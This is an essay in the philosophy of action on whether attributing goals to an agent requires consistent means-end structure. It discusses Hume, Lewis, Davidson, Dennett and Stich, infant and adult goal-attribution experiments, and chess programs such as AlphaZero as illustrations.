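# Does attributing goals to an agent require a consistent means-end structure?

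## Goals, desires and means-end chains

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what an agent does by saying that it has a certain goal. People attribute goals to one another, to animals and to some machines, but rarely one goal at a time. Someone who sees a neighbour buy timber, borrow a saw and clear a corner of the garden concludes that she wants to build a shed, partly because the smaller aims fit together as means to that end. Some philosophers hold that an agent whose aims did not fit together in this way would have no goals at all, while others hold that it would have goals but pursue them badly.

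### Hume's chain of ends

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thought nobody could have one. Hume called avoiding pain an "ultimate end", meaning that people never want it for the sake of anything else.

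The man could also have said that he needs health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. Health then serves two ends, so a person's aims look more like a branching network than a single line. Every branch still has to stop somewhere. Hume reasoned that if the man wanted each thing only for the sake of another, the series would run on for ever, so something must be desirable "on its own account". A circle would not solve the problem, because a man who wanted money for medicine, medicine for health, health for work and work for money would still want nothing for its own sake.

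Hume used the chain as part of an argument that reason cannot account for ultimate ends and that sentiment supplies them. The chain's structure does not depend on that conclusion. A philosopher who thinks reason can criticise a love of money for itself can still agree that the miser, asked why he wants things, eventually has no further end to cite.

Actions form chains too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes an agent who does A in order to do B, B in order to do C, and so on up to something she does for its own sake. A chain can have a single link, as when someone doodles or hums intentionally but for no particular reason.

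### Desires, intentions and goals

A desire, as philosophers use the word, is any state of wanting something, however mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or at least feel the urge to. The thought of tea pleases her and keeps coming back. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. The most widely held kind of theory defines desire by its effect on action. In a common version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, so the definition already includes beliefs about means.

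A person can have conflicting desires without being irrational. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that he might want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. It would be irrational to intend both while knowing this. An intention is a commitment to act, and it goes beyond even the strongest desire because the agent treats the matter as settled and plans around it. Ordinary speakers also distinguish the two. In an example from *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001), Brian talks and writes about marriage, and Lisa wonders whether he merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to.

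A goal is a state of affairs at which an agent directs its activity, or would direct it given the chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, a human agent has commonly adopted the goal after assessing the options. Having a goal therefore takes more than a passing wish, but it may take less than an intention. The encyclopedia's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) considers someone who believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car. He refuses to steal it, but sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. The entry suggests that arriving on time can reasonably remain his goal even if he cannot reasonably intend it.

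A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, like freedom from pain in Hume's example. A sub-goal is something the agent pursues because it believes that doing so will help bring about a further goal. The desire for a sub-goal is an instrumental desire. The top-level aim of a set of sub-goals is the final end behind them. An agent can want the same thing both as a final end and as a sub-goal. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

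"Means" covers more than tools and causes. Flicking a switch causes the light to go on, but playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it. A vaccination can be a means to finishing the school year because it prevents an illness that might have interfered. Many means only make the end more likely. Some philosophers distinguish the case in which an action is an instance of the end, as when someone refrains from shouting at a drunk outside the window because refraining is a way of being civil. They call the desire to refrain a realizer desire.

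### AlphaZero's queen

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the difference between a sub-goal and a final end with AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. It learned that games tend to go better for the side that keeps its queen, and in that sense it came to value the queen above the knights. Keeping the queen is a sub-goal, which AlphaZero pursues only because it usually helps achieve the final end of winning. When sacrificing the queen would win the game, AlphaZero gives it up.

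Petersen uses "value" in a deliberately thin sense, in which a system values something if its internal processing turns input into behaviour aimed at that thing. The example does not depend on whether the program feels anything. Whether a system could learn a final end, in the way AlphaZero learned about queens, is a separate problem.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimates piece values by fitting weights to 10,000 positions from AlphaZero's games against itself. Counting a pawn as 1, the knight is worth 3.05, the bishop 3.33, the rook 5.63 and the queen 9.5, close to the values in chess manuals. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) finds that the network learned piece values mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of a million-step training run and refined them afterwards. The rules fixed what counts as a win from the start, so the program did not have to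 discover that in the same way.

An observer who knew only that AlphaZero values a queen at 9.5 pawns might suppose that its goal was to collect queens. In most positions, trying to keep the queen and trying to win the game lead to similar moves, so only a position where they lead to different moves can show which goal AlphaZero is pursuing.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracks a chess network's choice of move layer by layer in a puzzle where a rook sacrifice wins the opponent's queen. The sacrifice is the most probable move through nearly all the layers, peaking at about 83 per cent in layer 10. Then a king move that had been below 1 per cent overtakes it and becomes the network's final choice at 53 per cent. Yet when the researchers applied the network's own evaluation to the position after each legal move, it gave the sacrifice a 99.5 per cent chance of winning and rated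 every alternative as losing. A single puzzle, chosen for close study, is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a system can contain the information that a certain means would achieve the win and still produce a different move. One could say that the network aims to win and made a mistake, or one could doubt that "aiming to win" describes it well.

### What means-end consistency requires

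Means-end consistency, which many authors call means-end coherence, is the fit between an agent's ends, its beliefs about what would achieve them, and the means it wants or takes. The beliefs need not be true. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is still consistent when she reaches for the tonic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exact version for intentions. An agent is inconsistent at a time *t* if all of the following hold:

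- at *t* it intends to do E;
- at *t* it believes that it will do E only if it intends, at *t*, to do M;
- at *t* it does not intend to do M.

The wording is careful because it has to exclude several kinds of case. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying is one way to get there can decline to fly, because she may prefer to go by sea, so the means has to be necessary. A dentist who believes that she cannot remove a tooth without causing pain has to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, which will occur whether she intends it or not. A new doctoral student who knows that she must one day submit the final paperwork need not intend to do so yet. With so many restrictions, genuine cases may be very rare, according to the entry.

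In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, the philosopher Michael Smith applies the requirement more broadly, to an agent's non-instrumental desires and its beliefs about means, whether or not the means are actions open to the agent. On his view, an agent can meet it locally, in one part of its mind, or more globally. This broader notion suits goal attribution better, since people attribute goals to animals and chess programs without assuming that they make plans. It is still narrower than coherent preference, which concerns how an agent ranks its options and is defined by formal axioms such as transitivity.

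One way an agent can lack means-end consistency is by not wanting a means that it knows about. For example, a man with a toothache may want the pain to stop and believe that only a dentist can stop it, yet have no desire at all to see one. This differs from the case of a man who wants to see a dentist but fears the drill more than the ache. His desires conflict, as desires can, but wanting a cure has still made him want to see a dentist.

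An agent may also keep pursuing a means after the end it served is gone. A woman takes Portuguese lessons because her firm is sending her to Lisbon. She learns that the firm has cancelled the posting, but keeps going to class out of habit. If she has instead come to enjoy the language for itself, there is no inconsistency, because the lessons now serve a new end. An observer who sees only her attendance cannot tell whether she goes out of habit or enjoyment.

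An agent may also pursue means that defeat one another. The encyclopedia gives an example from Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny needs both a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would certainly produce the bread, but it would use up the flour and leave none for the cake. The display would then fail, even though each step looks sensible as a means to the step above it.

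Incompatible sub-goals can still serve the same top-level aim, however. Bratman describes a player who tries two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the games are linked, and if both targets are about to be hit, the machines shut down. The player knows that he cannot hit both and sensibly tries for each. Bratman gives no figures, but suppose that each attempt would succeed three times in ten, independently of the other. Playing one game then wins 30 per cent of the time. Playing both wins when exactly one attempt would succeed, which happens 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the player is equally skilled at the two games, trying both is better whenever his chance on each is below one half.

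Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit each target, because rational intentions must be able to succeed together. His later *Rational Planning Agency* lists the consistency of plans, means-end coherence and stability over time as separate norms, so an agent can satisfy one and break another.

### Constituting, identifying and justifying a goal

Stephen Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* begins with someone who wants a soda and feeds coins into a vending machine. The example raises three questions. Would she want the soda at all if she had no inclination to do anything she believed would get her one? How does a bystander work out that she wants it? Does she have any good reason to want it, or to pay for it? Writers on goals often run these questions together, but answering one does not settle the others.

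The constitutive question is whether consistency is part of having a goal. Finlay answers that it is, at least for single desires, because wanting an end consists partly in being motivated towards what one believes to be the means. Interpretationists hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Their rules of interpretation require them to read the agent as largely consistent, so they make consistency a condition on the agent as a whole. The rival view is that a goal is an internal state with typical effects on action, feeling and thought. On this view, consistency is one of those effects, and an agent can fall short of it and keep the goal. Rationalists such as Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard hold that the desire for an end cannot by itself explain motivation towards the means, and that a rational agent also responds to a norm of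 reason.

Nearly everyone accepts that observers identify an agent's goals partly by seeing which end its actions would serve. Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of all the evidence determines what the agent wants. If goals are instead internal states, even the best interpretation may be wrong, because different states could produce the same behaviour.

The justifying question is whether the fit between an agent's attitudes makes a goal worth pursuing. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will do it, and intends to press the button. His attitudes fit together perfectly, and an observer could easily predict his behavior. Desire-based theories of reasons imply that he ought to intend to press the button. Value-based theories reject this conclusion because they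 tie reasons to what is valuable independently of anyone's desires. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige, 2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but ends themselves cannot. Under this doctrine, the madman's way of starting the war can be criticized as irrational, but his desire for the war cannot.

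## The view that having goals requires broad consistency

The madman who wants a nuclear war is easy to interpret, because what he does fits his aim. By contrast, interpretationists hold that a creature whose behaviour fitted no aim at all would have no goals, not even ones it pursued badly. The best case for their view comes from the philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, who agree on most of the argument but give different reasons for its last step.

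### From a single action to a pattern

People explain an action by citing a desire, a belief about how to satisfy it, or both. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, points out that when an explanation mentions only one of the two, the listener supplies the other. Someone told that a driver braked to stop the car assumes the driver believed braking would stop it. Many pairs of desire and belief would lead to the same action, so we cannot tell from the action alone which pair the agent had.

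Suppose Ruth scatters breadcrumbs on her lawn. She may want to feed the birds and believe that birds eat crumbs. She may want to get rid of a stale loaf and believe the lawn is a handy place for it. Or she may want her cat to catch a bird and believe the crumbs will bring one within reach. Each pair of desire and belief gives her a good reason to scatter the crumbs.

The next morning the stale bread has run out, so Ruth buys a fresh loaf and crumbles that. Someone who only wanted to get rid of old bread would have no reason to buy more. On the third morning she shuts the cat indoors before taking the crumbs out, which makes no sense if she wants the cat to catch a bird.

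| Ruth's desire | Scatters crumbs | Buys a fresh loaf to crumble | Shuts the cat in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feed the birds | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| To get rid of stale bread | Fits | Does not fit | Makes no difference |
| To help the cat catch a bird | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

Neither of the failed pairs is strictly impossible. Someone could defend the third by supposing that Ruth believes her cat can walk through closed doors. But in the evening she gets up to open the door for it, so the defender has to add another strange belief, and each repair causes a misfit somewhere else. Philosophers call the argument holistic because an interpreter has to test a desire against the agent's other attitudes and the rest of its conduct together. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, accepts that this involves a circle, since observers infer beliefs from behaviour by assuming desires,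 and infer desires by assuming beliefs. He thinks the only constraints from outside the circle are the creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed.

Suppose that Ruth's conduct had no pattern. On Tuesday she crumbles bread on the lawn, on Wednesday she chases the birds away and locks the bread in a safe, and on Thursday she waters the bread. An interpreter could invent a belief-desire pair for each act, but the pair that explained Tuesday's act would not explain Wednesday's. If he said that her desires change daily, he would have no more reason to say that she wanted to feed the birds on Tuesday than to pick any of the countless other pairs that fit that act equally well.

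The whole argument has five steps:

1. Any single action fits indefinitely many pairs of belief and desire.
2. An interpreter can narrow these down only by asking which pairs fit the rest of the agent's conduct.
3. If the conduct forms no pattern, no pair fits better than countless others.
4. An agent has a desire only if the best interpretation of all the facts assigns that desire to it.
5. A creature whose conduct forms no pattern therefore has no desires, and so no goals.

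The first three steps concern what an interpreter can work out, and only the fourth turns them into a claim about the creature. Someone who thinks goals are hidden states could accept the first three and say that patternless Ruth has goals nobody can discover. Critics of interpretationism, such as Fodor and Lepore in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, therefore have good reason to focus on the fourth.

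### Lewis: the meaning of "desire"

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, but nothing about his mind. Lewis asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means, not how anyone could find this out in practice. He calls the interpreter only a way of dramatizing the problem.

Lewis answers that ordinary people share a general theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. This theory implicitly defines "belief" and "desire", so a set of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the platitudes. A chess piece that moved only diagonally would not be a rook at all, because moving along rows and columns is part of what makes a piece a rook. Similarly,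 states that had none of the usual connections with conduct would not be desires. Lewis therefore supports the fourth step by appealing to what the word "desire" means.

One of Lewis's constraints, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state it in terms of decision theory. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An interpreter should assign beliefs and desires under which Karl's actual behaviour has at least as high an expected utility as any alternative. These beliefs and desires must therefore be coherent enough to compare his options in this way.

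Suppose, for example, that staying in bed is worth 2 to Ruth and the effort of taking the crumbs out is worth −1. She thinks the birds will eat the crumbs with probability *p*, and it is worth *v* to her if they do. Going out has the higher expected utility if *pv* − 1 > 2, that is, if *pv* > 3. A value of 4 with a probability of 0.8 meets this condition, and so does a value of 40 with a probability of 0.1. An observer therefore can't tell from one morning's behaviour whether her wish is mild and held with confidence or passionate and held with little hope.

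Ruth's choices on other mornings narrow the range. With *p* still at 0.8, if she also goes out on a wet day, when bed is worth 5, then *v* must be above 7.5. If she stays in on a snowy day, when bed is worth 9, then *v* must be below 12.5. But if she stays in on the wet day and goes out on the snowy one, *v* would have to be both below 7.5 and above 12.5, which is impossible. An interpreter could save the attribution by supposing that she was far more confident on the snowy day, but something in her experience should then explain why. If her choices clashed like this all the time and nothing explained it, no value of *v* would represent the strength of her desire better than any other.

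Consistency alone does not rule out some wild interpretations. Perhaps Ruth scatters crumbs to honour a god who lives under the lawn, likes fresh bread and dislikes cats. That fits all three mornings as well as feeding the birds does, and there are formal proofs that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goals. Lewis therefore adds a version of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should find an agent largely rational and largely right about its surroundings. A crude version of the rule assigns Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires wherever possible, but Lewis prefers to allow for differences between their lives. The interpreter should look for one way of learning from evidence, and one set of basic values, that would have led to the interpreter's attitudes given the interpreter's life and to Karl's attitudes given Karl's. Karl can then have made understandable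 mistakes or learned to like raw eel. The principle also counts against the idea that Ruth is honouring a god under the lawn, unless something in her life could have led her to believe in one.

Lewis later qualified this view in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he wrote that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", which would have been right if Karl were a unique being. If facts about others of Karl's kind also count, then someone who behaves chaotically might still have a desire, because he is in a state that normally plays the role of that desire in creatures like him. The consistency condition would then apply more strictly to the kind than to each member.

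### Davidson: what an interpreter could know

Davidson begins with speech. Suppose an interpreter hears a stranger say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. To conclude that the word means "rabbit", she has to assume that the speaker believes there is a rabbit there. But she cannot find out what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson concludes in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) that a theory of what a speaker means must also specify some of his beliefs. He compares this to decision theory, where an observer works out an agent's probabilities and values together. To get started, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly reasons as she does.

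Ludwig explains that Davidson later separated two parts of this assumption. The Principle of Coherence concerns the agent's rationality in thought and action, and the Principle of Correspondence concerns agreement between the agent's beliefs and the world. Coherence matters more for goals, because an interpreter who finds no reasonable connection between what someone thinks, wants and does cannot see that person as an agent, and so cannot see her as a speaker.

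Davidson's reason for the fourth step is that the mind is public. According to Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson held that people developed the concept of belief to make sense of one another, and that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything a speaker believes. So if no interpretation makes sense of a creature, the interpreter hasn't missed anything inside it. Davidson also held that only creatures with language have thoughts, a claim Ludwig calls controversial. It would mean that dogs, young infants and chess programs have no thoughts, however consistent their behaviour.

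### Dennett: patterns that predict

Dennett attributes goals to far more creatures and machines. His example in 1971 was a chess computer too complicated for its opponent to predict from its wiring or its program. The opponent can still work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In the same way, we can predict that a mouse will go toward the cheese if it sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, without knowing anything about its brain.

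A decade later, Dennett (1981) spelled out the rules in *True Believers*. The interpreter assigns the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have, given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and a series of "why" questions normally ends with one of these, as it did for Hume's man who exercised. Another rule is to attribute a desire for whatever the system believes to be the best means to its other ends. An interpreter who assigns the mouse a desire for the cheese, for example, also assigns it a desire to go where the cheese is. Means-end consistency is therefore part of Dennett's method of attribution from the beginning.

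Dennett also thinks that consistency is not enough for having goals. He imagines someone who claims that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. If so, the lectern should stay where it is, and it does. Its supposed attitudes are consistent, but the interpreter already knew that it would not move and chose the attitudes to match. With people and animals, attributing beliefs and desires lets an observer make predictions that they could not otherwise have made.

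Dennett argues that this does not depend on the observer's ignorance. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they see only the movements, he argues, they miss a real pattern, because thousands of different movements by different people would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. For Dennett, to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably and extensively predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He accepts the fourth step because he thinks having desires could consist only in showing such a pattern, so a creature without one has no desires.

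### Where the three disagree

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, uses the term "interpretivism" only for the view that an ideal interpreter's judgements about what someone believes and wants must match the truth. He counts Davidson and Dennett as interpretivists but not Lewis, since Lewis's account doesn't need the interpreter. Dennett's ideal interpreter reads people as we ordinarily do, but without lapses of attention or gaps in the evidence. Davidson's resembles a scientist in a strange land who at first knows only which sounds the inhabitants make and in what circumstances. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis's theory and traces several common objections to misunderstandings of how it is supposed to work.

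They also disagree about what happens when two interpretations are equally good. Davidson holds that if several theories make equally good sense of someone's behaviour, there is no fact about which is correct, since each captures everything relevant. Dennett agrees that rival interpretations could both fit, but thinks this hardly ever matters for creatures as complex as human beings. Lewis allows a tie between two imperfect interpretations, but holds as a creed, without argument, that two different sets of beliefs and desires could not both fit all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he writes, it would show that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

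This dispute affects how much the argument from patterns can show. Even if an agent must be consistent to have goals, its consistency may not determine which goals it has, according to Davidson. Lewis expects charity and the other constraints to settle most of what consistency leaves open.

### What "broadly" allows

All three accept that agents make mistakes. Lewis asks only that Karl fit the general theory "for the most part, more or less". Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when predictions fail. If Ruth once forgets to shut the cat in, the best interpretation is still that she wants to feed the birds and simply forgot, because a goal chosen to explain that one morning would be a worse explanation of what she does on all the others.

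Ludwig admits that there is no exact point at which a creature becomes too inconsistent to count as an agent, because the ordinary use of "agent" is vague. He relies on imagined cases in which someone's attitudes gradually become less coherent, making it less and less clear that one is still thinking about an agent. Dennett describes the same decline from the point of view of an interpreter trying to predict what a system will do. As the flaws add up, the interpreter can no longer count on the system's beliefs, desires and actions fitting together, and eventually finds it easier to make predictions from how the system is built.

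Psychologists have found plenty of mistakes in human reasoning. In the selection task, the experimenter lays out four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subject has to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule. Many people choose E and 5.

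Ludwig replies that an experimenter can call this an error only by assuming that the subjects understood the instructions, wanted to follow them and turned over cards for that purpose. On those assumptions, the subjects are already largely rational. They also see the mistake when someone explains it. Some philosophers, including Stephen Stich, still think the conceptual limits on irrationality are much looser than Davidson supposed. But the selection task by itself is not evidence against broad consistency, because the subjects' aims and actions fit together well except at one point in their reasoning.

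Davidson makes the stronger claim that an error is intelligible only against a largely rational background, and he describes irrationality as a "perturbation of reason". Suppose Ruth scatters soap flakes on the lawn one morning. An observer who has watched her for weeks can say that she mistook the box for oatmeal and was trying to feed the birds. If she had scattered buttons the day before and keys the day before that, the observer could not call the soap a mistake, because she would have no evident aim.

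Something similar applies to beliefs. Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when told they are not. To be wrong about *rabbits*, the man must have known a good deal about them, perhaps that they have long ears and hop. Otherwise it would be unclear what his belief was about.

Davidson's claim is persuasive about how people recognize errors, but whether an error could exist without the background depends again on the fourth step. The word "broadly" also makes the conclusion more modest than it first appears. It excludes only creatures far more disordered than the people in any reasoning experiment, so a person could have many conflicting aims, neglect the means to many of them, and still easily meet the condition.

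### How infants and adults attribute goals

Psychologists have studied whether people interpret agents in the way the second step of the argument describes. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that even infants apply a principle of rational action, according to which an agent takes the most efficient available route to its goal. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, describe the best-known test. Infants watched a small ball leap over an obstacle as it approached a large ball. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the small ball kept leaping than when it travelled straight to the large ball, even though they had already seen it leap. They seem to have expected the ball to keep its goal but change how it got there.

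In another experiment, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light with her forehead. The infants distinguished between an adult whose hands were free and one who could not use hers. Using the forehead is a sensible means only when the hands are unavailable.

Jessica Sommerville and Amanda Woodward tested whether infants recognize a sub-goal. An agent faced two cloths of different colours, each with a different toy on it out of reach, and repeatedly pulled one cloth to get the toy on it. The researchers then swapped the toys. Twelve-month-olds were more surprised when the agent grasped the same cloth, which now held the other toy, than when she grasped the other cloth. They apparently understood that she wanted the cloth only to get the toy. The effect disappeared when the toys lay beside the cloths, so that pulling a cloth would not bring a toy closer.

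Infants also take account of what the agent passed up. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon showed 5-month-olds a box that moved by itself towards a cone. The infants expected the box to go to the cone again if a cylinder had also been there from the start, but had no expectation if the cylinder appeared only later. In a later study of infants about a year old, a second object affected their expectations only if the agent could see it. Like the observer of Ruth, the infants seem to have used further facts to decide between goals that fitted the same movement.

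These experiments may show less about desire than they seem to. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, distinguish a goal, the outcome to which an action is directed, from a goal-state, such as the intention that directs the action. An infant could link the ball's path to an outcome without thinking that the ball wants anything. Infants' surprise at the leaping ball is consistent with either explanation.

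### Problems with the efficiency principle

Butterfill, in *Mindreading & Joint Action*, examines two versions of the principle. In Csibra and Gergely's version, a goal explains an action if and only if the action appears to be the most justifiable one available for reaching that goal. In Victoria Southgate and colleagues' version, an agent spends as little energy as its body allows on reaching its goal. Butterfill raises three objections.

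Many actions efficiently produce side effects that the agent does not intend. Scattering crumbs is a very efficient way to make a lawn untidy, but Ruth may not want an untidy lawn. Agents also trade effort against reliability. Someone who carries two cups of coffee in two trips uses extra energy to avoid spilling any. Finally, the observer may be a poor judge of what is efficient for the agent. An expert climber's best route can look like a pointless detour to a novice.

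Butterfill suggests replacing efficiency with planning, so that an outcome is the goal of an action if a certain planning mechanism, given the task of producing that outcome, would plan that action. An observer could use the planning processes that control her own movements, and drop a candidate goal when the agent's movements no longer match her plan for achieving it. This allows for trade-offs, because the planner already makes them, and it reduces mismatches when observer and agent have similar skills. It is less clear whether this solves the problem of side effects, because a planner with the task of making the lawn untidy might also scatter crumbs.

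Interpretationists can answer that problem because they never proposed to infer a goal from a single action. Side effects usually stop looking like goals once the interpreter considers what else the agent does. If Ruth wanted an untidy lawn, for example, she would not rake it on Saturdays. So Butterfill's objection counts against efficiency as a complete rule for identifying the goal of a single action, and it supports the interpretationists' second step.

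### When the movement itself becomes the goal

People dancing, praying or exercising move deliberately, often without reaching for or going to anything. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, asked what goals adults attribute in such cases. They ran three online experiments with American adults, using short animations of a character called Tim.

In the first, with 128 participants, Tim jumped, slid left and back, jumped, slid right and back, then repeated the sequence. For 26 participants, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, and the same movements put each ball in the box of its colour. All 26 said Tim intended to sort the balls, and none said he intended just to move that way. The other 102 saw the movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said Tim intended the movements themselves, while 33 suggested an outside goal, such as reaching for something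 high up.

These answers affected what the participants expected next. The researchers had arranged the last ball so that sorting it correctly would break the left-right pattern. Of the 43 people in the empty-space group who had named only a movement as the goal, 36 expected the pattern to continue, compared with 2 of the 26 who saw the balls. Seeing a movement as the goal therefore led to definite predictions, whereas the story about the lectern does not.

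The second experiment tested whether people name the movement only when it looks intentional. In one version, Tim was asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of 30 participants called the movement his goal, compared with 14 of 30 when he seemed to move by himself. To check whether people describe movements simply because they have nothing else to say, the researchers also asked what Tim was keeping secret, and nobody said it was his movements.

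In the third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he only moved towards the box, none of 30 participants said the jumping was his goal. When he jumped towards it and then away again, 10 of 30 did. With further changes of direction the figures were 12, 13 and 10, so additional repetition made little difference. The answers changed because the path was no longer an efficient way to reach the box.

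Schachner and Carey explain these results with Bayesian reasoning, in which observers weigh how probable each goal is beforehand and how well it predicts what they see. They compare this to guessing whether a computer is printing only even numbers or only powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but most people would favour powers of two. There are 50 even numbers from 2 to 100 but only 6 powers of two, so if the computer picks at random from that range, the chance of printing 16 and then 64 is 1 in 2,500 under the first rule and 1 in 36 under the second, about 69 times as high. "He wants to move like that" resembles the even-number rule because some version of it fits any movement. Observers should therefore fall back on it only when no goal outside the movement itself fits well.

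The results support that account, but people did not always resort to naming movement as the goal. In all four versions of the third experiment in which Tim turned back, more participants named an outside goal than named the jumping. Some suggested that he was teasing the box, or that he wanted to put the star in and was hesitating. They still explained Tim's path in terms of the box, and adjusted the attitudes they attributed to him until it made sense, much as an interpreter would do with Ruth.

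### What observers can show about goals

The experiments are good evidence that people use means-end fit to identify goals, but they do not show that goals consist in such fit. Dennett notes that realists compare having a belief to having a virus, whose presence an observer can often guess reliably. A doctor may diagnose the virus from a pattern of symptoms, but having it is not the same as showing the pattern. If goals were internal states that usually caused efficient action, people would learn to look for efficiency, and the infants and adults in these studies would probably have responded as they did.

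Besides, Tim was an animated drawing and had no goals, yet all 26 people who saw the coloured balls attributed an intention to him. Ordinary methods of attribution can therefore produce a confident and unanimous mistake. Interpretationists can reply that their ideal interpreter would know about the animator, but that interpreter would know far more than any participant did. The fourth step of their argument would then need support from something other than the experiments.

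Ellis raises a similar question about Davidson's view. Even if we can interpret a speaker only by finding him largely rational, why should the conditions for successful interpretation show what minds are? Ellis finds little explicit justification in Davidson's work, and what he does find already assumes that interpretation has this importance. He concludes that Davidson's view of mind comes before the arguments about interpretation and does not follow from them, but he does not conclude that Davidson was wrong.

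Lewis can make better use of the experiments because he thinks common sense defines what a desire is. On his account, what ordinary people take for granted about goals is evidence about the concept. If people regularly attributed goals without caring whether the agent's actions served them, the Rationalization Principle would not be a platitude. The studies support him on this point. They give less support to the further claim that a creature with no pattern would have no goals. When Tim moved about in empty space, only 2 of the 102 participants said he had no intention, and nearly everyone else who answered attributed one to him.

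## The view that inconsistent agents can have goals

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, disputes Dennett's claim that when predictions fail, interpreters look for missing information or unusual goals before they question an agent's rationality. In Stich's example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. The customer will probably assume that the boy is not very good at sums yet. The customer could instead interpret the boy as consistent by supposing that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat, but few people would think of either explanation first. Stich agrees that interpreters do as Dennett says when they cannot imagine making the mistake themselves. But he argues that when the mistake is familiar, they accept that the person got it wrong and go on attributing beliefs and goals to him as before.

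### Stich's objection to an ideal standard

Dennett's interpreter starts from what an ideally rational system would believe, want and do. Stich argues that nobody can coherently describe such a system as miscalculating or forgetting, because it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. He imagines an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. The astronaut knew that a nearby asteroid was pulling on the craft, but forgot to allow for it. Stich finds nothing paradoxical in this explanation, and thinks people could hardly blame or excuse one another without explanations like it.

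Stich finds two responses in Dennett's work. On one, which Stich calls the hard line, beliefs and desires cannot coherently describe a person when he contradicts himself, and an observer has to explain the lapse by how the person is built. In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett takes roughly this line on a boy selling lemonade who gives two cents too little change. He argues that there may be no fact about exactly what the boy believes, for example whether he thinks the subtraction comes out two lower or thinks the coins in his hand add up to more than they do. Even if Dennett is right about the boy's beliefs, the boy's goal is much less doubtful. He is trying to sell lemonade and give the right change, and he would hand over the two cents if someone pointed out the mistake.

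On the soft line, theorists first describe the ideal system and then a range of imperfect ones, each with its own defects of memory or reasoning. Dennett had doubts about this too. He compared permitting some level of error to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. The comparison is weaker than it looks as an objection, because two people can still be playing chess when one of them has just made an illegal move. Under the tournament laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player's first illegal move normally gives the opponent two extra minutes, and only a second one loses the game.

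Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one, but he doubts that anyone knows what an agent ideally ought to want. He asks, for example, whether a person or a frog should want as many offspring as possible. He also describes Brown, who collects spiders, though they are worth nothing and he doesn't find them pretty. Brown dislikes heat, yet he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a species that lives only there. Brown obviously wants the spider, though it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want it.

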